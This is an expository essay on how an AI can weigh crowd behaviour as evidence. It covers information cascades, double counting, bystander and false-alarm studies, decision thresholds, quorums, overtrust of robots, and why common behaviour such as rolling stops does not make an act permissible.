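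A copied choice can still be excellent evidence for an AI if the person being copied is likely to know what is happening. Forty people who follow a firefighter out of a building provide about as much evidence as the firefighter alone, which may be plenty. If they were following a stranger who was looking for the toilets, they would provide only as much evidence as that stranger.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

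A cascade of a thousand people contains only the information of its first few members, so a modest amount of new information can end it. Suppose a loudspeaker in the station announces that the exit is on the right, and such announcements are correct 65% of the time. The announcement is weaker evidence than a single traveller's memory, but it lowers the likelihood ratio for the left passage from 3.05 to 1.64, which is low enough that a traveller who remembers the exit on the right will now go right. People's choices then depend on their own memories again, so those behind can learn from those choices.

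Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such announcements help when each announcement, like each person's signal, is right 75% of the time. Without announcements, 81% of groups are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. This rises to 86% with an average of one announcement per thousand people, and to 98% with an average of ten.

They offer a possible real case from a village in New Mexico, where 84 farmers were choosing whether to plant a new hybrid maize. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share planting it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the new maize tasted worse.

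Other kinds of uniform behaviour become stronger as more people join. If people queue because others rebuke anyone who doesn't, a longer queue means more people to object. This difference could help an AI tell a rule from a cascade. Minor contrary news may end a cascade within minutes, while people who expect a rebuke will probably keep queuing.

Because people copy one another, a sudden change of direction is also not strong evidence in itself. If everyone in a station turns and heads for another passage, they may all have heard a reliable announcement, or a few may have turned and the rest followed. In the same way, a crowd can run from a supposed gunshot when no shot was fired.

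### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters had chosen at random. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held one marked "a" and two marked "b". Participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing a guess, so each heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the earlier balls.

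If the first two participants each draw an "a" and announce urn A, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. A third who draws a "b" should still announce A, because the odds now favour it by 2 to 1. Many participants did this. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) replicated the experiment and also tested a version that rewarded participants for agreeing with one another, which again produced substantial cascades.

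These experiments show that people can reason their way into a cascade, but not how common cascades are elsewhere, because the participants knew exactly how good everyone's information was and could not talk to each other. Travellers in a real station could ask one another, or see somebody come back from a dead end.

### Do people follow too much or too little?

A cascade contains little information, but Eyster and Rabin (2010) argue in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that people often don't realise this. If 100 diners go one after another to restaurant A, a rational observer infers about two private tips in its favour, while an observer who forgets that the diners were watching each other infers 100.

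The same mistake distorts judgement even when people state exactly how confident they are. The second person's statement already includes the first person's information. If everyone after that treats all earlier statements as independent, the third person counts the first person's information twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the fifth eight times. If that information was misleading, the group can become more and more certain of something false. Eyster and Rabin simulated this with signals of varying strength. The tenth person in a group of naive reasoners gave the truth a probability of 5% or less in 11% of cases, compared with 0.2% for rational reasoners.

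*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it came from a single source as when they came from independent sources.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) seems to show the opposite. It combined data from 13 cascade experiments and identified the situations in which participants would have earned more by following the others than by trusting their own signal. In those situations they earned 53% of what was possible, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

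In a reanalysis, *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker had. They pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters had fixed it in advance. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of experiments, they found that participants chose correctly 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Participants still did much better when they should have followed their own signal, choosing correctly 92% of the time.

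*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found this reluctance even where there was no reasoning to distrust, so distrust of other people's reasoning could explain only some of it. Pairs of people in Chennai, India, guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Each partner drew some balls, and both earned more if their guesses were accurate. Participants could learn about their partner's draws by talking, but their guesses responded 54% less to those draws than to their own. The gap was still 41% when they sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out. In a larger online experiment it was 17%, and it almost disappeared when participants no longer had to click a button to make their own draws. People seem to value information more when it takes effort to get.

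Eyster and Rabin's theory is compatible with Weizsäcker's finding. Weizsäcker measured how much weight people give to others' choices relative to their own information, while Eyster and Rabin's theory is about whether people notice that some of those choices repeat the same information. Someone can give each choice too little weight and still count the same information more than once.

Suppose a traveller in the station gives each earlier choice a quarter of the weight he gives his own memory. The table measures evidence in units of one memory, so two independent memories that agree would count as 2.

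| Travellers ahead, all going left | What their choices are worth | What this traveller thinks they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 25 |

He trusts his own memory when two people are ahead of him, although he should follow them. When a hundred are ahead, he is right to follow but far too confident, and a reliable announcement that should change his mind will not. Eyster and Rabin cite a laboratory result that fits this pattern, in which participants were less likely to break away from longer cascades.

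*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) describes a direct test in which each participant received a secret number and had to estimate the sum of everyone's numbers so far. When participants went one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the previous person's estimate, and 75% did so. They earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

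The task became much harder when four participants went at once. All four people in the second round had added up the same four numbers from the first. To avoid counting those numbers four times, someone in the third round had to add the second-round entries and subtract three times the first-round total. Participants subtracted anything in only about 35% of such cases. By the end, most groups' estimates were more than ten times too extreme, and participants would have earned more by ignoring one another.

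Not every experiment finds this kind of double counting. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), participants stated their beliefs one after another, and overconfidence in their own information explained the results better than double counting did. Double counting is easiest to avoid when people take turns like this, as they also did in the easier version of the number task.

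An AI that learned from human judgements could pick up both errors. It would then ignore two witnesses who had a better view than it did, and trust a crowd of a hundred who had copied one person.

### Signs of independence

An AI can seldom ask a crowd who copied whom, but it can look for signs. None of them proves that people acted independently.

Timing is the easiest to measure. If two drivers swerve within a tenth of a second of each other, neither can have been reacting to the other, because people don't respond that fast. But both may have been reacting to the same thing, such as a horn or a flash of sunlight, in which case their swerves are one piece of evidence about the road rather than two. People who act at the same moment may also have watched the same earlier people, as the groups of four in the number experiment did. A delay is equally ambiguous, because the driver behind reaches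 the oil later and would swerve later even without copying.

People in different places are less likely to share a mistake. If drivers coming from opposite directions all steer around the same spot, a trick of the light is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably affect only one side. An AI should also check whether the people could see each other and whether they might have had the same information from elsewhere. Office workers on three floors who all head for the stairs may each have smelled smoke, or they may all have read the same mistaken text message.

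When people with different goals do the same thing, they are less likely to be on a shared errand. The diners who made a detour to the tray rack, for example, were heading for different exits. But different goals are little evidence against copying, since a tourist and a commuter can follow the same stranger.

An action that takes effort or money is usually better evidence than one that takes neither, as with the distant tray rack. In the station, a toll on the left passage could even end the copying. Once the cascade to the left has begun, a traveller who remembers the exit on the right thinks the left passage is 57% likely to be correct and the right passage 43%. Going left has an advantage of 14 percentage points, so a toll worth more than about 14% of the value of getting out would send that traveller to the right. The travellers who still paid to go left would be those who remembered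 the exit there, so their choices would again be evidence of where it is.

Queues can work like this toll. Eyster and Rabin found that if diners slightly dislike waiting, rational ones eventually learn which restaurant is better, because those with information against the popular one leave as its queue grows. Naive diners, however, may queue permanently at the worse restaurant. People's willingness to pay or wait shows how strongly they believe something, but they may believe it only because they have counted the same evidence many times.

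One dissenter can provide more evidence than a crowd of followers. Suppose one driver swerves, two others copy, and a fourth, far enough back to judge independently, drives straight on. The two copies add no evidence, and the fourth driver's choice offsets the first's, so the probability of a hazard returns to 1%. A car that counted all four as independent would put it at 45%. Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner showed in 2009 that it can even be best to follow the minority. If some people know the answer and others know nothing, and an observer can't see who acted first, the lone dissenter may be the one who knows.

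But dissenters may also be careless, badly informed or there for a different purpose, and some dissent can't be seen. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reports cascade experiments in which participants saw how many people before them had invested, but not how many had decided against it. Similarly, a robot at the door of an office building can count the people who leave, but not those who heard the same noise and stayed at their desks.

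When people would visibly break away if they disagreed, the fact that nobody does is also evidence. Suppose ten drivers follow the first around a patch of road. Each has a 20% chance of a clear view and would drive straight on if the road looked safe, but would otherwise follow. If there were a hazard, all ten would follow. If there were no hazard, all ten would follow only if none had a clear view, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9, so the ten followers together provide about as much evidence as one more driver swerving independently.

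### When someone stages the agreement

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert showed how easily one person can imitate a crowd. He pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps, which estimates traffic from the movement of phones, showed a jam on an almost empty street. According to Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, the false jam caused navigation to send real cars another way. Weckert confirmed the story, which some people had doubted, in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020).

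The software treated the phones as 99 slow road users, but they were all moving with one man as he walked, so they should have counted as one observation. The software could have detected this because the phones were within about a metre of each other, moved at the same speed and turned at the same moments. A formula like Landolfi and Dragan's would instead have given such close agreement a great deal of weight.

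Android Authority (2020) reported that the false jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty, and that one car passing at normal speed was enough to clear it. That single contrary reading was good evidence that the road was clear, because nobody can drive at normal speed through a real jam.

Staging a crowd in the street is harder than filling a cart with phones, but an AI that reliably follows groups gives people a reason to try. Three accomplices could steer a delivery robot into an alley by walking around an empty patch of pavement. Watching more closely might not help, because a well-staged detour would look the same as a real one. The robot has to consider who would benefit if it followed, and look for evidence that the same people could not easily fake, such as a message from its operator or the behaviour of passers-by who arrive later. It should also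 be more suspicious of a crowd that would lead it somewhere isolated than of one that would only make it wait.

### Crowds of identical machines

Some crowds now consist partly of machines, which can all make the same mistake without copying one another. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a line of 23 Waymo cars in San Francisco behind a van that had apparently parked in the second lane. A double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. Each car probably stopped either because of the same rule in the same software or because the car in front was in the way, so the whole line was little better evidence of an emergency than its first car. Another AI that counted 23 stopped cars might have wrongly concluded that something serious had happened ahead.

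Machines can also behave alike for a reason that has nothing to do with the road. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos that did not move on green, until she called the police. If two human drivers both refused to move on green, that would be good evidence of a danger ahead. It is weaker evidence when the cars run the same software, because they might have the same fault.

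Suppose a flaw in one fleet's software makes every car swerve on the same 5% of safe roads, perhaps because it mistakes certain shadows for obstacles. However many of these cars swerve, the probability that they would all do so without a hazard is at least 5%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20. With a prior of 1%, even a thousand swerving cars could not raise the probability of a hazard above 17%. If a human driver then swerved independently, with the usual ratio of 9, the probability could rise to 65%. An AI therefore needs to recognise which of its neighbours are machines and, if possible, whose software they run.

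An AI should discount agreement from copies of itself most of all. If a car's software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, another car of the same model will probably make the same mistake. People may also be copying the AI. If a robot stops in a corridor and the people behind it stop because it did, their stopping gives it no new reason to stay there. Language models that read one another's answers can also start a cascade of copying.

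But machines have an advantage over the travellers in the station, who could see only what the others did. Cars in one fleet can send each other their sensor readings as well as their decisions. A car that receives a scan of clear road from the far side of the van has evidence it could not have got from watching 23 cars stand still. The shared software may still misread the scan, but the cars would at least be pooling their observations, as the voters pooled their memories.

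## When do groups misjudge an emergency?

The travellers who copied one another into the wrong passage lost only a few minutes, but a shared mistake in an emergency can kill people. A group may stay where it is despite a real danger (a miss) or run from a danger that doesn't exist (a false alarm). An AI that relies on people's behaviour could make either mistake along with them.

### The smoke-filled room

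*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, describes an experiment on how groups miss emergencies. Male students filled in a questionnaire in a room, and after a few minutes smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters let it continue for six minutes, by which time it obscured the students' vision. Some students were alone, some were with two other participants, and some were with two assistants who posed as students and ignored the smoke.

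| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two passive confederates | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three real participants | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If the students in each group of three had acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups. Students were also slower to notice the smoke when they were with other people. Of those who were alone, 63% noticed it within five seconds, compared with 26% of those who were with others, perhaps because people avoid looking around in front of strangers.

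Afterwards, the students who had stayed said they had decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning or even a "truth gas". Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room, although the results show otherwise. If an AI asked such people why they were staying, they would therefore answer sincerely but leave out the main reason.

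Latané and Darley's explanation is now called pluralistic ignorance. People in a group hide their doubts, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that they have no doubts. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that the smoke is dangerous, and assumes that each of the two others would stay calm with probability 0.5 if it were and 0.9 if it weren't. Each calm face then has a likelihood ratio of 0.56, and seeing two lowers the student's estimate of the danger to 3%. But if the others are also keeping still until they see what everyone else does, they will look equally calm whether or not the smoke is dangerous. Their calm then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

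The first few people in an informational cascade act on their own information, but the three students in the smoke-filled room are all waiting for one another, so they may never reveal what any of them knows.

A more recent experiment shows that one other person can push people towards either mistake. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, sounded a fire alarm while 150 participants were busy with a task. Compared with participants who were alone, those beside a confederate who ignored the alarm were less likely to leave, and those whose confederate left were more likely to, although the confederate knew nothing about a fire in either case.

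### Bystanders who do help

Later studies largely confirmed that people are less likely to act when others are present. In *Bystander Effect*, Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

But part of this effect has a different cause. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, participants heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. They couldn't see how the other listeners reacted, so they could not have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Latané and Darley argued that each participant felt less responsible because somebody else might help, an effect they called diffusion of responsibility. Inaction from this cause gives an AI even less evidence about the danger than inaction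 from pluralistic ignorance, because people who think somebody else will call an ambulance may be quite sure that one is needed.

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, found more hopeful results in security camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019).

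These findings are compatible, because the laboratory studies mostly measured how likely each person was to help, while Philpot and colleagues counted whether anyone did. If ten bystanders each have a 20% chance of helping, and decide independently, at least one will help 89% of the time.

The kind of emergency also matters. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, and the presence of others sometimes made people more likely to help. This may be because a fight is easy to recognise, so people have less need to look at one another to find out what is happening. The danger itself may matter less, since *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) reports that in filmed incidents, the likelihood of intervention was unrelated to how dangerous the situation was.

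An AI should therefore treat inaction as stronger evidence in some settings than in others. Nobody intervenes in about one real conflict in ten. If bystanders almost never intervene in a harmless scuffle between friends, then everyone walking past on a street has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 for a real conflict. In the smoke-filled room, five of the eight groups did nothing. If groups never report harmless steam, their inaction has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 for a real emergency, so a robot that has detected smoke should lower its estimate of the danger only slightly.

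### Running from attacks that never happened

Researchers have studied false alarms less. Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, searched a decade of news reports for crowds that reacted to an imagined attack or similar threat. They found 126 incidents, and people clearly ran in 26 of them. The causes included fights, an exploding e-cigarette, an overheating laptop and a menu board that fell over with a bang. The running injured 19 people, 16 of them in a single incident. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that newspapers are more likely to report dramatic incidents, so many quieter false alarms are probably missing.

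The false alarms peaked in 2017, as did deaths from terrorism in Britain. False alarms also rose after Islamist groups carried out attacks in Europe in 2015, but not after a far-right attacker killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Barr and colleagues suggest that people in Britain felt less threatened by the Norway attack because they did not see themselves as targets. In Bayesian terms, recent attacks raise the prior probability of another, so a weaker signal is enough to make people run.

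The largest incident began at Oxford Circus, a London Underground station, on 24 November 2017, the busiest shopping day of the year. Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a collective false alarm*, reconstructed it from videos, news reports, social media and interviews with 39 people who were there. At about 4:35 p.m., two men had an altercation on a crowded platform, and some people thought they heard gunshots. Three minutes later, the police were receiving reports of gunfire, and armed officers arrived in less than a minute. People fled in waves, some as far as Marble Arch, 0.8 miles away. The police stood down at 6:04 p.m. after finding no sign of an attack.

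Only four of the 39 interviewees had heard the supposed shots. About half first noticed something wrong when they saw other people running. Many of the 25 who saw police took the officers' weapons and urgency as confirmation of an attack.

But the police were there because people had called them. They received about 600 false reports of gunshots, and their arrival then made the reports more believable. An AI that counted the calls, the running crowd and the armed officers as three independent signs of an attack would have become almost certain that there was one, although all three came from people mistaking the same noise for gunfire. It would have done better to ask whether anyone had seen a gunman or a person with a gunshot wound.

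### Is it panic?

Barr and colleagues object to newspapers' description of the Oxford Street incident as a stampede caused by mass panic, because these terms imply that people ran without thinking and cared only about themselves. Several interviewees hesitated and looked for more information before they ran. Others walked away, filmed or tried to find out what was happening. In the earlier review, fewer than half of the 26 incidents with running involved pushing, trampling or similar behaviour, and news articles mentioned such behaviour more often than videos showed it.

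"Panic" also implies that people overreacted, which is hard to establish. *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that a reaction that looks excessive afterwards may have been reasonable given what the person knew. It adds that ignoring danger signs or responding too slowly probably kills more people than overreacting does. According to the 2022 review, British official guidance advises that the first indication of an attack is often people moving in the same direction and forming a large crowd.

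The figures for 2017 suggest this advice was sensible. The review lists ten false alarms that year in which people ran, and there were five major attacks. If each attack also made one crowd run, about a third of the running crowds were fleeing a real attack. Even if the newspapers missed nine out of ten false alarms, the share would still be about 5% (5 in 105), so a shopper who saw people running in terror could rationally have joined them.

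However, the interviews may make the crowd look calmer than it was, because they took place more than four years later and the researchers excluded people with high scores for anxiety or depression, to avoid distressing them. In a 2016 experiment in a virtual building, described by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, participants under high stress were more strongly influenced by where others went, which can cause dangerous overcrowding.

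Fleeing can also be deadly. In Turin in June 2017, a crowd in a fairly enclosed square mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and fled. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. Each person may have had a good reason to run, but an AI should not conclude from this that the crowd was right about the danger or that joining it would have been safe.

### How probable must a danger be?

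Since an AI will often have to respond before it is sure, it needs to know how probable a danger must be to justify acting. Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse the outcome is than if the AI had acted in time. If the AI acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because it makes a mistake only when there is no danger. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. It should therefore act when

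p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. The car behind the three swerving drivers should therefore slow down even if the second and third copied the first, which left the probability of a hazard at 8%. If the harm of a false alarm is 1, slowing down has an expected harm of 0.92, since it is unnecessary 92% of the time, while driving on has an expected harm of 0.08 × 20, or 1.6.

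Pluralistic ignorance is harmful because it can push a person's estimate of the danger below the same threshold. A student who thinks there is a 10% chance of a dangerous fire should report the smoke, but will stay seated after wrongly lowering that estimate to 3% because the others look calm.

A low threshold produces many false alarms. An AI that acts on a 5% probability of an emergency will be wrong 19 times out of 20. This is acceptable if a car only slows down for a moment, but people will soon ignore a robot that keeps sounding a siren for nothing. Barr and colleagues found only one false alarm in Northern Ireland and suggest that people there may have become used to hoax bomb alerts, of which the police recorded 363 in 2010. The threshold should therefore account for the harm done when false alarms lead people to disregard a later warning.

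### When acting is dangerous too

The threshold belongs to a particular action, so an AI needs a different one for each thing it might do. Suppose the hidden hazard would cause 21 units of harm. An action costs A units whether or not the hazard exists, and prevents a share s of the harm. The action is then worth taking when

p > A / (21 × s)

Slowing down counts as 1 unit of harm. If it prevents all the harm from the emergency, the threshold is still 1/21, because a miss causes 21 units of harm but avoids the 1 unit from slowing down, a net harm of 20 units. The table compares slowing down with more dangerous actions, assuming in each row that the only alternative is to drive on as normal.

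| Action | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down early | 1 | All | 5% |
| Slow down late | 1 | Half | 10% |
| Brake hard with a car close behind | 5 | All | 24% |
| Swerve across the oncoming lane | 15 | All | 71% |

If the second and third drivers certainly copied the first, the probability is 8%, which justifies slowing down early but none of the other actions in the table. If there is a one in ten chance that they copied, the probability is 41%, which justifies braking hard. Only independent swerves, which make the probability 88%, justify crossing the oncoming lane. If crossing could cause more than 21 units of harm, for example because a bus is coming the other way, no amount of evidence from other drivers would justify it.

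An action that cannot be undone needs further caution, because taking it gives up the chance to learn more first. Suppose a warehouse robot sees the staff hurry out and puts the probability of a fire at 40%. Turning on the sprinklers would ruin 8 units' worth of stock but prevent 21 units of harm if there is a fire. Never turning them on would lead to an expected loss of 8.4 units (40% of 21), which is more than 8, so under the threshold rule the robot should turn them on.

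But suppose the robot could find out for certain within a minute by looking into the next room, and that in a real fire the delay would add 2 units of harm. It would then need the sprinklers only 40% of the time, with a total harm of 10 units in those cases, including the delay. The expected harm from checking first is therefore 4 units, half that from acting at once. In the meantime, the robot can alert the staff and move out of the exit route, since it can reverse both if there is no fire.

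### Waiting for a quorum

Many animals limit false alarms by reacting only once enough others have. Biologists call the required number a quorum. *Decision-making process during collective movement initiation in golden snub-nosed monkeys* gives examples from groups deciding whether to set off: chacma baboons need about five followers, and Verreaux's sifakas, a kind of lemur, need three.

Someone who judges alone can usually miss fewer real dangers only by accepting more false alarms. Max Wolf and colleagues showed in *Accurate Decisions in an Uncertain World* (2013) that a group using a quorum can reduce both errors. Suppose an AI is watching ten people who judge independently, and each reacts to a real danger 70% of the time and to a harmless event 20% of the time. The AI uses a quorum if it reacts only when enough of them do.

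| Rule | Reacts to a real danger | Reacts to a harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one person | 70% | 20% |
| At least 1 of 10 | Nearly 100% | 89% |
| At least 3 of 10 | Nearly 100% | 32% |
| At least 4 of 10 | 99% | 12% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 95% | 3% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 85% | 0.6% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 38% | Less than 0.1% |

Quorums of four, five and six are better than a single person at both detecting real dangers and avoiding false alarms. In a large group, a quorum works if it lies between the share of people who react when there is no danger (here 20%) and the share who react when there is one (here 70%). The number of people reacting will then usually exceed the quorum only when the danger is real.

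Wolf and colleagues tested this by asking people to detect a predator. The participants first decided alone, then saw what the others had chosen and decided again. They made more correct detections and fewer false alarms the second time, and larger groups improved more. The participants also set their quorums between the rates of correct detections and false alarms, as the theory recommends, and adjusted them to how well the group performed.

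*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a majority is often not the best quorum when a group can either miss a real emergency or raise a false alarm. Suppose a gas is hard to smell, so that each of ten people independently reacts to a real leak only 40% of the time, and to a harmless smell 5% of the time. A robot that waited for six of them to react would detect just 17% of leaks, fewer than the 40% it would detect by following one person. If it waited for three, it would detect 83% of leaks and respond to only about 1% of harmless smells.

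Pooling judgments has similar benefits in medicine. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), groups of radiologists detected more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than their best member. Most of the gain came with the first nine radiologists, so an AI may not need a large crowd if the people in it judge independently.

All of these results depend on that independence. If nine of the ten people copy the first, the whole group reacts to 70% of real dangers and 20% of harmless events, so every quorum in the table performs like a single person. If there is a 50% chance that they are copying, a quorum of five detects 83% of dangers and reacts to 12% of harmless events. That is still better than following one person, but false alarms are more than three times as common as when everyone judges independently.

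A quorum also fails if everybody waits for it. If each student in the smoke-filled room needed to see one other person get up first, nobody would move. Wolf and colleagues avoided this by having people decide alone before they saw the others' choices. A robot can do the same by recording what its own sensors indicate before it looks at the crowd. It should not wait for a quorum when its own evidence is enough to act on.

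The right quorum also depends on the prior and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. With a prior of 1% and the rates in the table, the probability of danger is 4% if five people react and five stay calm, and 27% if six react and four stay calm. A car with a threshold of 5% should slow down when the sixth person reacts. But waiting for more reactions takes time, and the people who have stayed calm so far may just be slow. *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination* (2024) explains that animals facing an imminent attack often react to only one or a few others, which is faster but leads to more mistakes. An AI can compromise by slowing down when the first person reacts and waiting for more people to react before it does anything drastic.

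### When people follow the machine

People may also treat a robot's behaviour as evidence. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly and took a wrong turn. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participants came out, the robot pointed them to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although they could have left by the marked door they had entered by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

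In smaller follow-up tests, the researchers found that people stopped following the robot only if it made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*.

The participants may have guessed that they were in no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness. The robot also carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so the results may not apply to one that delivers laundry. But the problem does not seem limited to one experiment. Alan Wagner, a co-author, summarised later work in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) and concluded that people still tend to rely on robots when they should not.

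A robot that watches people for signs of danger can be misled by people who are copying it. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a hospital waiting room because its battery is low, just as visitors notice a burning smell. Two of them take its departure as a sign of fire and follow it out. If the robot doesn't recognise that they are copying it, it may treat their departure as evidence of danger, raise the alarm and cause everyone else to leave. It could prevent the misunderstanding by announcing that it is going to recharge.

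If a robot has no smoke sensor and keeps working while a room fills with smoke, it may mislead people in the same way as Latané and Darley's passive confederates, particularly if people assume that a machine would have detected a fire. A robot that does detect smoke should say so at once, even if everyone in the room looks calm.

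## When does common behaviour fail to make something permissible?

The students who ignored the smoke were wrong about a fact, but people can also share a bad habit when they have the facts right. Most drivers know what a stop sign requires, yet many roll past one on a quiet street. A driverless car that observes them has good evidence that the behaviour is common, but much weaker evidence that it is legal.

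How weak this evidence is depends on how many people would do the act even if it were illegal. Suppose nine in ten drivers would roll through a junction if it were legal, and six in ten would if it were illegal, because the police seldom fine anyone. Seeing one driver roll through then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of its being legal. The car can also see the sign and knows the traffic code, so it might start with a probability of one in 10,000 that stopping is optional. Seeing ten independent drivers roll through would raise that to about 0.6%. The sign is better evidence of the rule than the drivers are, unlike in the cafeteria with the tray rack, where nobody had told the robot the rule and behaviour was the best evidence it had.

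Widespread disobedience sometimes shows that a rule has lapsed. If every driver ignores a temporary 20 mph sign that a road crew left behind, the drivers are probably right, and a self-driving car can check for signs of roadwork, such as barriers or fresh tar. In *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), West Virginia's highest court also required more than disobedience. It held that a criminal law can become unenforceable through disuse, but only if people have openly broken it for a long time, the authorities have conspicuously declined to enforce it, and the act is not wrong in itself. Few other American courts accept this doctrine.

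### Stolen wood in the Petrified Forest

Robert Cialdini, whose work on littering had distinguished descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of), later showed how easily information about descriptive norms can weaken injunctive ones. Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona was losing an estimated 14 tons of fossilised wood a year, mostly because visitors pocketed small pieces. For *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact* (2006), Cialdini and colleagues left marked pieces along the paths, changed the signs at the entrances and counted how many pieces went missing.

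One sign told visitors that many past visitors had removed wood and so changed the forest, and pictured several people doing it. Visitors then took 7.92% of the marked pieces. When another sign asked them not to remove wood and pictured a single thief, they took 1.67%. The popular book *Yes!* (2008), by Noah Goldstein, Steve Martin and Cialdini, gives a figure of 2.92% for periods without a sign, so theft was nearly three times as high with the first sign, which was meant to prevent it.

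The counts behind these figures may be small, since the percentages would fit 19, 4 and 7 pieces out of 240. The two signs also differed in more than one way, because only the second made a request. But the comparison that matters here is with no sign, and it suggests that people can know an act is wrong and still do it more when they hear that it is common.

The first sign was also misleading, though accurate. Many visitors had taken wood, but even in the worst condition 92% of the marked pieces stayed where they were. A camera system that logs thefts but not visitors who leave the wood alone would likewise overestimate how common theft is, even before it judged whether theft is allowed.

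Commonness seems to affect moral judgement as well as behaviour. For *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (2018), Björn Lindström and colleagues ran nine experiments that varied how often participants saw others act generously or selfishly. Participants judged both kinds of act more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common, and they judged common acts faster. In computer simulations, agents that used this shortcut produced norms that stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly, much as real norms do.

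The shortcut of judging common behaviour to be permissible often works, because most of what people commonly do is harmless. But people used it just as much when judging selfish acts. It also creates a problem for an AI that asks bystanders whether something is acceptable. They have watched everyone do it too, so their answer may partly repeat what the AI has already seen. Human ratings used to train an AI could carry the same bias.

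### The rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla added a rolling-stop feature to some of its cars through an update to Full Self-Driving (Beta), software that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the regulator NHTSA, a car could cross a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had switched the feature on. It did so only when it had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

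Many people who roll through stop signs are probably less careful than that. But none of the conditions concerned whether the car was allowed to skip the stop. The owner's setting could not give it permission either, because an owner cannot waive a traffic law.

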